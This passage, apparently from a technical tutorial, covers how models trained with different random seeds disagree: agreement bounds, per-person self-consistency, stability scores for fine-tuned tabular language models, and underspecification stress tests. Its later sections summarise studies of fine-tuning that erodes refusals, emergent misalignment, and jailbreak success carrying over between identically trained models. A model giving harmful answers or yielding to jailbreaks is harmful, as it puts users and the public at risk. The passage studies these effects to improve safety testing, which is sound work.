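Suppose *r* of the *K* models misclassify a particular case. The other *K* − *r* models get it right, so *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree, out of *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs in total. Averaging over all cases gives:

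average agreement = 1 − average of *r*(*K* − *r*) ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

The average of *r* is fixed at μ = *KL*, because counting errors case by case gives the same total as counting them model by model. The average of *r*(*K* − *r*) therefore equals *K*μ minus the average of *r*², so disagreement is greatest when the average of *r*² is smallest.

That happens when the errors are spread evenly. If one case has at least two more errors than another, moving an error from the first to the second lowers the sum of the squares. For example, 1² + 5² is 26, while 2² + 4² is 20. The process stops when every case has either the whole number just below μ or the one just above it. If δ now stands for the fractional part of μ, a share δ of cases have the higher number, and the average of *r*² is μ² + δ(1 − δ). Substituting this gives the bound:

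average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

For 10 models with 30% error, μ is 3 and δ is 0. Agreement is lowest when exactly three models misclassify each case, so that 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree on it. Average agreement is therefore at least 1 − 21/45, or 53%. A pool reaches this minimum if ten cases are arranged in a circle and model 1 misclassifies cases 1 to 3, model 2 misclassifies cases 2 to 4, and so on. Every model then has 30% error, three models misclassify each case, and ambiguity is 100%. If all ten models misclassified the same three cases, each would still have 30% error, but they would agree on every case.

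The hundred-point example also reaches the bound. Its four classifiers have 25% error, so μ is 1, three of the six pairs disagree on each point, and agreement is 50%. With only two models, the bound is 1 − 2*L*, which is the same limit on churn as before. As the pool grows, the bound approaches 1 − 2*L*(1 − *L*), which is 58% for models with 30% error.

The bank can use the bound before it trains any alternatives by setting *L* to R(h₀) + ε, the highest error a near-best model can have. With a 10% baseline error and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, any ten near-best models must agree at least 78% of the time on average.

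Actual agreement is usually higher, because models tend to err on the same cases. In Singh and Castillo's data on Catalan prisoners, two models agreed 91% of the time, well above the bound. If the bank's runs were calibrated as defined in the previous section, models with 10% error would agree on about 90% of applicants, while the bound for a large pool guarantees only 82%. A pool with 90% agreement overall could still be evenly split on a fifth of applicants.

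## Estimating how stable one person's prediction is

A refused applicant cares how likely another training run would have been to approve the loan, and the average churn between the bank's models doesn't show this. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question through self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training procedure agree about one input.

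To estimate it, the bank trains *B* models and counts their votes on the applicant. If B₀ models refuse and B₁ approve, then B₀ × B₁ of the *B*(*B* − 1)/2 possible pairs disagree, so:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [*B*(*B* − 1)]

Cooper and colleagues usually train 101 models, each on its own bootstrap resample. If 80 of them refuse an applicant and 21 approve, 1,680 of the 5,050 pairs of models disagree. The score is the share of pairs that agree, which is 0.67 in this case.

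| Votes for the more common prediction | Votes against | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 31 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 21 | 0.67 |
| 87 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 96 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0 | 1.00 |

Reaching a score of 0.75 requires at least 87 votes on one side, because 86 votes give 0.745. The scale starts near 0.5 because two models guessing at random would agree half the time.

The score describes the training procedure, not the decision the applicant received. If 80 models refuse the applicant and 21 approve, the score is 0.67 whichever model the bank deployed. But a new training run would reverse a refusal about 21% of the time and an approval about 79% of the time, so the bank should report the votes along with the score.

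Even with 101 models, the estimate is somewhat uncertain. If they split 80 to 21, the 95% confidence interval for the true self-consistency is about 0.58 to 0.76. With ten models and an 8 to 2 split, the interval is 0.5 to 0.89, which is so wide that it is almost useless to the applicant.

Like churn, self-consistency can be calculated without knowing the true outcome, but it depends on the decision threshold.

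### From one person back to the average

The average self-consistency of all applicants equals one minus the average churn of all pairs of models. One minus an applicant's self-consistency is the share of pairs that disagree about that applicant, and a pair's churn is the share of applicants on whom its two models disagree. The average of either share is therefore the total number of disagreements divided by the number of pairs times the number of applicants. In the hundred-point example, average self-consistency and average churn are both 50%.

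An average churn of 10% could mean that a fifth of applicants have a 50% chance of either decision, or that every applicant's decision is reversed in about 5% of runs. The bank can tell which is the case only from the individual scores.

Singh and Castillo apply the formula to any finite set of models. They combined models from several seeds because each seed's set was too small for a useful measurement. The score for a selected set like this is the chance that two of its members agree, which may differ from the chance that a rerun would agree.

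### How unstable individual predictions are

Cooper and colleagues begin with 100 logistic regressions trained on different resamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another person. If the models had differed only in their random seeds, they would probably have agreed about both people.

They then trained 101 random forests, each combining the votes of many decision trees, and repeated the experiment on ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. About half of the people in the COMPAS test data scored below 0.7, meaning that no more than 82 of the 101 forests gave the same prediction for them. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. These figures imply an average churn of at least about 20%.

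Predictions were much more stable on Old Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, where most people had self-consistency above 0.9. Self-consistency measured on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and a different kind of model might also give different scores on the same task.

To compare groups, Cooper and colleagues plot the share of each group that falls below each level of self-consistency, then measure the area between the two curves. If one group's scores were all 0.06 lower than the other's, the area would be 0.06. On COMPAS, the area between racial groups was 0.007, so the groups were about equally unstable. On Old Adult, men's predictions were less stable than women's. The paper gives the area as 0.127 in one passage and 0.063 in another, but even the smaller figure is nine times the COMPAS figure. Cooper and colleagues rarely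 saw such a gap across their datasets.

Marx and colleagues found a much larger racial gap in the COMPAS data on violent crime, but they measured ambiguity, which even a very rare near-best model can raise. Self-consistency depends instead on how often retraining reverses a prediction. The studies also used different models and data.

Stability can also vary with the true outcome. Prastalo and Jablonka found that on their three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class changed two to four times as often as predictions for the common one. One dataset records whether drug molecules enter the brain. Churn was 5.2% for the 78% of test molecules that do and 18.0% for the rest. If few of the bank's borrowers default, its predictions may be least stable for the borrowers who will.

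Medical researchers have studied the same problem with risk scores. Prastalo and Jablonka describe work by Riley and Collins, who retrained clinical models on 1,000 bootstrap samples and found that individual patients' estimated risks varied considerably. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) uses simulated people whose true risks are known and retrains models 100 times per setting. Overall performance barely varied between runs of the same kind of model. Individual risk estimates varied much more when training involved random choices. When the data were resampled, the amount of variation depended on the model's flexibility and the person's level of risk.

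### Stable predictions that are wrong

All 101 models can give an applicant the same wrong prediction, because they are trained on resamples of the same records and can share any flaw in them. If the bank has wrongly recorded a type of borrower as defaulting, most resamples will contain the error, and every model may predict that such applicants will default.

Stable predictions are still right more often than unstable ones. On Old Adult, a single random forest was wrong about 17% of the time. Among people with a self-consistency of at least 0.75, the majority vote was wrong about 8% of the time.

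*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025), the published version of the study by Zhou and colleagues, reports how often two of its five fine-tuned language models agreed on each task and how often both were right. On tasks with two possible answers, subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of cases both got wrong. The last column shows that share divided by the error rate, which is the chance that another run repeats a given mistake.

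| Task | Error rate | Agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Chance of repeating a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 5.5% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 3.9% | 71% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 15.0% | 94.8% | 82.4% | 12.3% | 83% |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 21.0% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| WiC, word meanings | 31.6% | 79.1% | 58.0% | 21.1% | 67% |
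| COPA, causes and effects | 26.8% | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6% | 40% |

On BoolQ, most mistakes recur from run to run, so comparing two runs would reveal few of them. On COPA, most of the first run's mistakes disappear in a second run, but about as many new ones appear.

Bui and colleagues also found that answers tended to be more stable on tasks with larger training sets. Across 13 language tasks, the logarithm of training-set size had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with agreement, though other differences between the tasks could explain this. No seed did best across the tasks, including 42, which some programmers believe is especially good.

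Five models trained with different seeds are enough to estimate average agreement, but not the stability of a single answer. With five models, a question's agreement score can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.4, and a question that one model in ten would answer differently has a 59% chance of scoring 1.

### Why one model's confidence is not enough

A confident prediction, one whose score is far from the decision threshold, can still change when the model is retrained if the score varies enough between runs. Measuring that variation takes more than one run. Suppose two applicants each average 0.7 across runs and the threshold is 0.5. Almost no run will refuse the applicant whose score has a standard deviation of 0.05, but about 16% will refuse the one whose standard deviation is 0.2.

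A model can be calibrated even if its prediction for one person is unstable. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the people it scores at 0.7 will repay. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, other models from the same procedure might give those people different scores.

Prastalo and Jablonka tested how well confidence identifies fragile predictions. On each of their nine chemistry datasets, they ranked the test molecules by how often their predicted labels changed between the ten retrained networks, and separately by the entropy of a single model's prediction. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels, so with two labels it is highest at a score of 0.5. The top tenth of molecules in the retraining ranking accounted for 25% to 60% of all label changes. The top tenth by entropy accounted for 21% to 47%, and entropy did worse on every dataset.

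The paper presents this as a benefit of training one extra bootstrap model, but the figures appear to come from all ten. Ten models disagree most when they split 5 to 5 on a case, and then 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 56%. On the porous-materials dataset, where churn is 21.8%, a tenth of the materials can therefore account for at most 25.5% of the changes. The reported figure is 24.6%, and a single extra model could hardly identify the evenly split cases so precisely. A ranking based on the same ten models that define the changes would also beat entropy by construction.

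Ranking by entropy caught between 71% and 97% as many changes as that nearly unbeatable ranking, so confidence was a fairly useful guide for these small networks. A chemist who trained one extra model and reviewed the 30% of molecules it ranked as least stable would catch 48% to 83% of the changes, compared with 58% to 100% using all ten models and 30% by picking at random. It remains uncertain whether one extra model beats entropy.

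Confidence is an especially poor guide when only the top few cases are selected. Prastalo and Jablonka listed the ten highest-scoring molecules from each retrained model. On a dataset about chemicals that cause mutations, two lists shared fewer than one molecule on average, and on the most stable dataset they shared about seven. Many molecules had scores near the top, so small shifts in score changed which ones made the list. A bank awarding ten grants could likewise get a different top ten from each version of its model, even if every version approved the same applicants.

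### Predicting which decisions an update will change

Before replacing its model, the bank may want to know which customers' predictions are likely to change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether disagreement among models trained on the old data could identify such cases. They trained networks in sets of five, each with a different random seed, and flagged every case on which at least two near-best models disagreed. They then retrained on more data and counted how many of the cases whose predictions changed had been flagged. They trained the old model on 95% of the full dataset to test a small update and on half of it to test a large one.

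On a dataset about credit customers who might default, the method flagged 5.3% of cases. Applied to 10,000 customers, the published rates give these numbers:

| | 530 flagged customers | 9,470 other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by a small update | 247 (47%) | 43 (0.5%) |
| Predictions changed by a large update | 235 (44%) | 265 (2.8%) |

After a small update, flagged customers were about 100 times as likely as unflagged ones to get a different prediction. Flagged customers accounted for 85% of the changed predictions after the small update but only 47% after a large one, probably because new seeds don't show what the model would learn from new records. A bank that expects a large update should therefore also try flagging cases with models trained on resampled data.

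Across three datasets, the flags caught 73% to 85% of the changes from small updates and 47% to 68% of those from large ones. The 68% figure, from the mortgage data, is doubtful because the method flagged 2.1% of cases there and the large update changed 4.2%, so the flags could cover at most about half of the changes.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues repeated the test with networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. The flags covered 81% to 91% of the predictions that small updates changed, but they also covered 10% to 14% of all cases, and flagging that many makes it easier to include the ones that change. For these networks, a single model's uncertainty was a good indicator of which predictions a small update would change. For standard networks, the relationship varied by dataset. The uncertainty-aware networks' scores also did not do well at identifying which of the standard networks'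 predictions would change, so the bank has to measure uncertainty on the kind of model it uses.

### Estimating stability without retraining

Training 101 small models takes little compute, but fine-tuning a large language model 101 times may take a lot. Some organisations now use language models to classify rows of a table, especially when they have few labelled examples. They turn each row into text, such as "The age is 42", and fine-tune the model to answer with a label.

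Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, estimate stability from one fine-tuned model. They first fine-tuned a language model several times on simple two-dimensional data, changing only the seed. Each resulting model had small pockets where it predicted one label inside regions where it was mostly confident of the other, and the pockets' locations changed with the seed. If a model has pockets near an applicant, fine-tuning with another seed could produce a pocket that includes the applicant and so change the prediction.

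The method looks for such pockets around the applicant's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. It slightly alters the embedding in *k* random ways and records the probability that the model gives to its original prediction each time. The local stability score is then:

stability = average nearby probability − average distance between the nearby probabilities and the original one

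Suppose a model gives two applicants each a probability of 0.9. For the first applicant, the nearby probabilities are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, so their average is 0.90, their average distance from 0.9 is 0.012, and stability is 0.89. For the second, the nearby probabilities are 0.90, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.80, so the average is 0.65, the average distance is 0.25, and stability is 0.40.

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It concerns the average score that an applicant would get across all the fine-tuned models the procedure could produce. For a margin ε:

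probability that (average score ≥ stability − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−*k*ε²/32)

The proof assumes that, near the applicant, each fine-tuned model's scores and their slopes are close to the average model's. It also assumes a limit on how sharply the scores can curve. The margin has to exceed a minimum that grows as these conditions loosen, and the bank can't calculate that minimum from one model.

The guarantee is very weak at the sample size used in the experiments, 30 nearby points. For an applicant with a stability of 0.8 and a margin of 0.3, it ensures only that the average score has at least an 8% chance of being 0.5 or higher. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,065 points. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the average score, not to each retrained model's score. If two thirds of retrained models score an applicant at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2, the average is 0.6, but the applicant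 would still be refused under a third of the models.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 versions of T0, an older language model, on each of six datasets. They then compared the ranking of cases by actual disagreement among the 40 with the rankings produced by three cheaper methods. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings match perfectly, ignoring direction. These are the results with 128 training examples:

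| Dataset | Confidence | Dropout | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Local stability did best on five of the six datasets, often by a wide margin, but confidence did slightly better on German Credit, the closest match to the bank's problem. Some of the paper's disagreement figures are inconsistent. For Diabetes, it reports that switching to one other model could change 17% of predictions, but that only 13% of cases had any conflict among the models. The first figure can't exceed the second, so the correlations for that dataset may also contain errors.

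Calculating local stability is much faster than training many models. On the Adult data, training and running 100 models took about 551 minutes, while training one model and calculating local stability took 24 minutes. On a hospital dataset with about 100,000 records, training one model took 3.5 hours, so training 40 would have taken more than five days. In the hospital data, 20% of predictions had a confidence of at least 0.75 but a local stability below 0.75. Hamman and colleagues call these predictions confident but unstable, though they didn't retrain the model to see whether the predictions changed.

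The method requires access to the model's embeddings, which rules out many commercial language models. The bank must also choose how far to move the embedding. If the distance is too small, local stability is almost the same as confidence, and if it is too large, the altered embeddings no longer represent the applicant.

A high correlation shows that the method ranks people in roughly the right order, but not how likely each person's prediction is to change. A local stability of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of runs would agree. To interpret the scores, the bank could fine-tune a modest number of extra models once and measure how often predictions changed at each level of local stability. It could then use those rates to estimate how likely a new applicant's prediction is to change, and repeat the check whenever it changed the training procedure.

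## Testing equally accurate models on data unlike the training data

Ten versions of the bank's model can be almost equally accurate on past applicants and still disagree about people unlike any in its records, such as applicants from a region where the bank has just opened. Each version may have learned to use different clues. The versions mostly agree as long as those clues occur together, as they do in the records. If new applicants show some of the clues without the others, some versions may still predict well while others predict badly.

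D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on test data from the same source as the training data. This causes harm when those models behave differently on other data, because the bank can't tell from ordinary test data which kind of model it has.

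### How it differs from overfitting and biased data

An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training set, so it makes more errors on new cases, even those from the same source. An ordinary test on such cases reveals overfitting, but models from an underspecified procedure all pass it.

Biased training data is harder to distinguish from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from ink marks that doctors had drawn around those they thought were cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photographs don't show, the most accurate model for those photographs had to use the ink. Every well-trained version would then use it and do worse on patients without ink marks.

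Now suppose that each lesion's appearance was enough to diagnose it. A model could then reach the same accuracy by using the ink, the lesion or both, and the seed could determine which. Only some versions would fail without the ink.

| Problem | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Versions with different seeds on new kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Clearly lower than on the training data | Usually all do badly |
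| Biased training data | High | Fail in the same way |
| Underspecification | High and nearly equal | Some fail, others don't |

Retraining therefore helps the bank find the cause of a failure. If only some versions fail, the procedure can produce a suitable model, and the bank needs a way to identify it. If all of them fail in the same way, the bank probably needs different data. But with a model such as logistic regression, the bank has to vary more than the seed before concluding that the data is the problem.

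### Why early data can't settle an epidemic's peak

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can still catch the disease, *I* who are infected and *R* who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at this rate:

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D

β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes:

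dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. From early case counts we can estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. The table shows three pairs of values that all give growth of 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days. The peak, which is the largest share of the population infected at one time, equals 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD).

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Peak share infected |
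|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48% |

In a city of a million people, the same early counts are compatible with a peak of 15,000 infections or of nearly half a million. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so its form was correct, but their forecasts still differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started, an arbitrary choice much like a random seed.

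More early counts would barely help, but a different kind of data can. If doctors measure how long patients stay infectious, that fixes D, and the growth rate then gives β. Similarly, a test that represents a requirement of a trained model's use can help distinguish between equally accurate models.

### The test procedure

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification in these steps:

1. Train several models with the same procedure, changing only the seed or another minor choice.
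2. Confirm that the models have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data.
3. Run a stress test, which checks a stated requirement that ordinary test data doesn't check.
4. Compare the spread between models on the stress test with their spread on ordinary test data.
5. Check whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test results. If it does, the models weren't really equal, and the bank could simply choose the most accurate one.
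6. Check that the differences are too large or too consistent to be luck on the particular test cases.

Three kinds of stress test can reveal differences between equally accurate models. One compares accuracy between groups, such as younger and older applicants. Another measures accuracy on data from a new setting. A third changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the predictions change. For instance, a bank could change the branch listed on each loan application and count how many decisions change, without needing to know who repaid.

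In step 4, a small stress test can mislead because luck alone produces a wider spread with fewer cases. The formula from the section on accuracy, √(churn / (2*n*)), accounts for this. For the bank's ten versions, the standard deviation due to luck was 0.22 percentage points on 10,000 past applicants. On 1,000 borrowers from the new region, with 16% churn, it should be 0.89 points. An observed spread of 0.9 points on those borrowers would be four times the spread on past applicants but no evidence of underspecification. A spread of 2 points would be good evidence, because it is more than 1.4 times the spread expected from luck for ten equally good versions.

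D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing the seed along with other conventional choices, such as the learning rate or the method for setting starting weights, would reveal far more variety.

### Three early cases

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pre-trained model. They tested every copy on ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

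| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The test on pixelated pictures has 50,000 images, so chance could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, which reflects real differences between the copies. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, on a test where the average accuracy is below 20%. Ordinary accuracy did not predict which copies would do well. The larger network was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies varied more on altered contrast and ObjectNet.

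Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Most of that increase came from the pictures being harder. Error rose from 24% to 74%, and disagreement was about a third of the two copies' combined error rates on both tests. The spread in accuracy is better evidence, and on ObjectNet it was small but larger than chance would produce.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions had different starting weights and were tested on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. How well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. There were only 287 new-camera images, compared with 3,712 ordinary ones, but a test that allowed for this gave a 0.7% probability that chance would produce such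 a gap. Two versions whose risk scores were about equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. In a clinic that used the new camera, a score of 30% could therefore correspond to a different actual risk depending on which version the clinic had.

A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions was less convincing. For one of four skin types, accuracy varied between versions by an amount that chance alone would match or exceed 3% of the time. But across four such tests, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

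To test for gender associations, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test paired "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model without gender associations would rate both pairs equally. They measured the correlation between each model's gap in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession. Across the 100 models, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all of them did about equally well on the ordinary task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model.

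But bias tests can themselves be unreliable. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, which they attribute to small or poorly written tests rather than real differences in bias. D'Amour and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy tended to have similar scores, so those differences are systematic, though they may not match the bias that users would encounter.

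### Choosing a model by its stress-test results

If the differences are systematic, the bank can use a stress test to choose between its versions, whereas small differences in ordinary accuracy are not a useful basis for choosing. As with accuracy, it should choose a version using one set of cases and measure that version's performance on another.

Adding a requirement doesn't have to make the model less accurate on ordinary data, since the bank is choosing among models that are already equally accurate on it. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Versions trained with different random seeds varied in how much their predictions depended on the time of day when staff recorded the data. When the researchers removed the time stamps and retrained the network, it predicted just as well on ordinary test data.

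But a version that meets one requirement may not meet another. Jordan found that accuracy on sketches hardly predicted accuracy on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that results on stress tests for spelling errors, negation and other difficulties were mostly only weakly related to each other. The bank therefore has to test for each requirement separately, and the more requirements it has, the more versions it may need to train before one meets them all.

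### Language models that differ only in their seed

Newer work follows whole sets of language models through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds in van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias runs. The convergence and divergence they found happened in four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the models are similar because they have learned almost nothing.
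2. From step 16 to 256, they learn how common each token is. This is the same for every model, and their predictions converge sharply.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they begin to use the preceding text, each in its own way, and their predictions diverge.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more similar again, while the smallest barely do.

The models got better at predicting text throughout training, even while their predictions were becoming less alike. By the end, they agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and rare words, which carry most of an answer's meaning. On the rarest tokens, their predictions were less alike than before training.

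Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was consistent between most seeds, but agreement on individual answers ended at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give different answers 37.5% of the time.

These models are small, and Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones would agree more. But some abilities appear in one training run and not in another with a model of the same size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores from different seeds can fall into two separate groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern: a model either solves a task reliably or fails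 it, and larger models are more likely to succeed. The average score is misleading in such cases. If three runs in ten score 95% and the other seven score 25%, the average is 46%, which is far from the score of any run.

### Harmful answers after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a public language model on their own data, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

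Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Part of this range is probably luck. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, luck could give each score a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so five scores would typically span up to about 5 points. The reported range of 9 points is nearly twice that, but it is the largest among many settings. Fraser and colleagues also didn't check whether the five models were equally good at ordinary tasks, so their result shows that the seed matters but doesn't strictly show that the procedure is underspecified.

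Much larger models can also vary with the random seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. Two of the models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds, while three others, with 30 to 671 billion, did so with only one.

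The seeds differed less than the three split results suggest. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale, though only the larger change was statistically significant. Two seeds are enough to show that a single run can be misleading, but not to estimate how often misalignment occurs.

Changing the training procedure doesn't always change the outcome, either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to find better-aligned versions of one narrowly fine-tuned model by varying the learning schedule. None of the strong runs was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. For that task, the harmful behaviour may come from the data itself, as with the ink marks. If so, retraining won't remove it.

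### Keeping training apart from sampling

A language model's answers also vary without retraining. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fixed models, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Even at temperature zero, the classification changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of rounding on graphics processors and partly because the language model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

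Fraser and colleagues tested their models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. At 0.7, sampling adds to the differences that the training seed causes. The range from 0.73 to 0.82 appears to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, so not all of it is due to training.

Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 2 points from retraining alone and 1.5 points from sampling alone. Testing each model once gives a combined standard deviation of 2.5 points, because independent variances add. Averaging four tests of each model lowers this to 2.1. More tests per model would bring it closer to 2 but never below, because only averaging over more training runs can reduce the variation from retraining.

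Researchers who can't afford to retrain a model several times sometimes sample its answers several times instead. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, reports five sets of answers from each of two trained models and acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining with several seeds.

### What one tested model shows about its successor

A stress test gives direct evidence about the model tested, but D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating the result as a fact about the training procedure. If one version passes and the bank knows nothing else, that result is consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a failure rate as high as 95% among retrained versions. The limit falls to 45% if five versions all pass, and to 26% if ten do.

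The best evidence on how far results carry over comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model answers it instead of refusing. They started with 75 models of one billion parameters, pre-trained on 25 collections of text with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each prompt succeeded on each model. They then correlated these success rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise.

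| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates | The same type of attack works best on both | A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one does so on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

New safety training on the same pre-trained model did little to change the model's weak points. A new pretraining run changed them much more, and also using different pretraining data made only a small further difference. So if a developer pre-trains a model again on the same data, a list of the old model's weak points is only a partial guide to the new one's, but it is still useful. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run.

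Keeping the old seed wouldn't solve this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The average correlation between models from the three runs was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that tiny numerical differences grow during training.

The overall jailbreak success rate depends more on the data. The estimates are imprecise, but the pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Even so, a researcher who compared two datasets using one model trained on each would rank them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

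Chang and colleagues' automatic judge missed many refusals, so it put the average success rate at 53%, while the corrected figure is about 28%. When they labelled answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs. It remains open whether much larger models behave the same way. Chang and colleagues also cite older work on BERT in which a new pretraining seed changed ordinary task predictions less than a new fine-tuning seed did, so which stage matters more may depend on the behaviour.

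The safest rule for the bank is to repeat its stress tests on every model it is about to use, however small the change to the training procedure. Regulators face a similar question. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI asks developers to publish summaries of their safety reports where this would reduce risk, but exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Chang and colleagues' results suggest that training on the same data as a tested model is weak evidence that a new model is as safe.

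### Differences that nobody thought to test for

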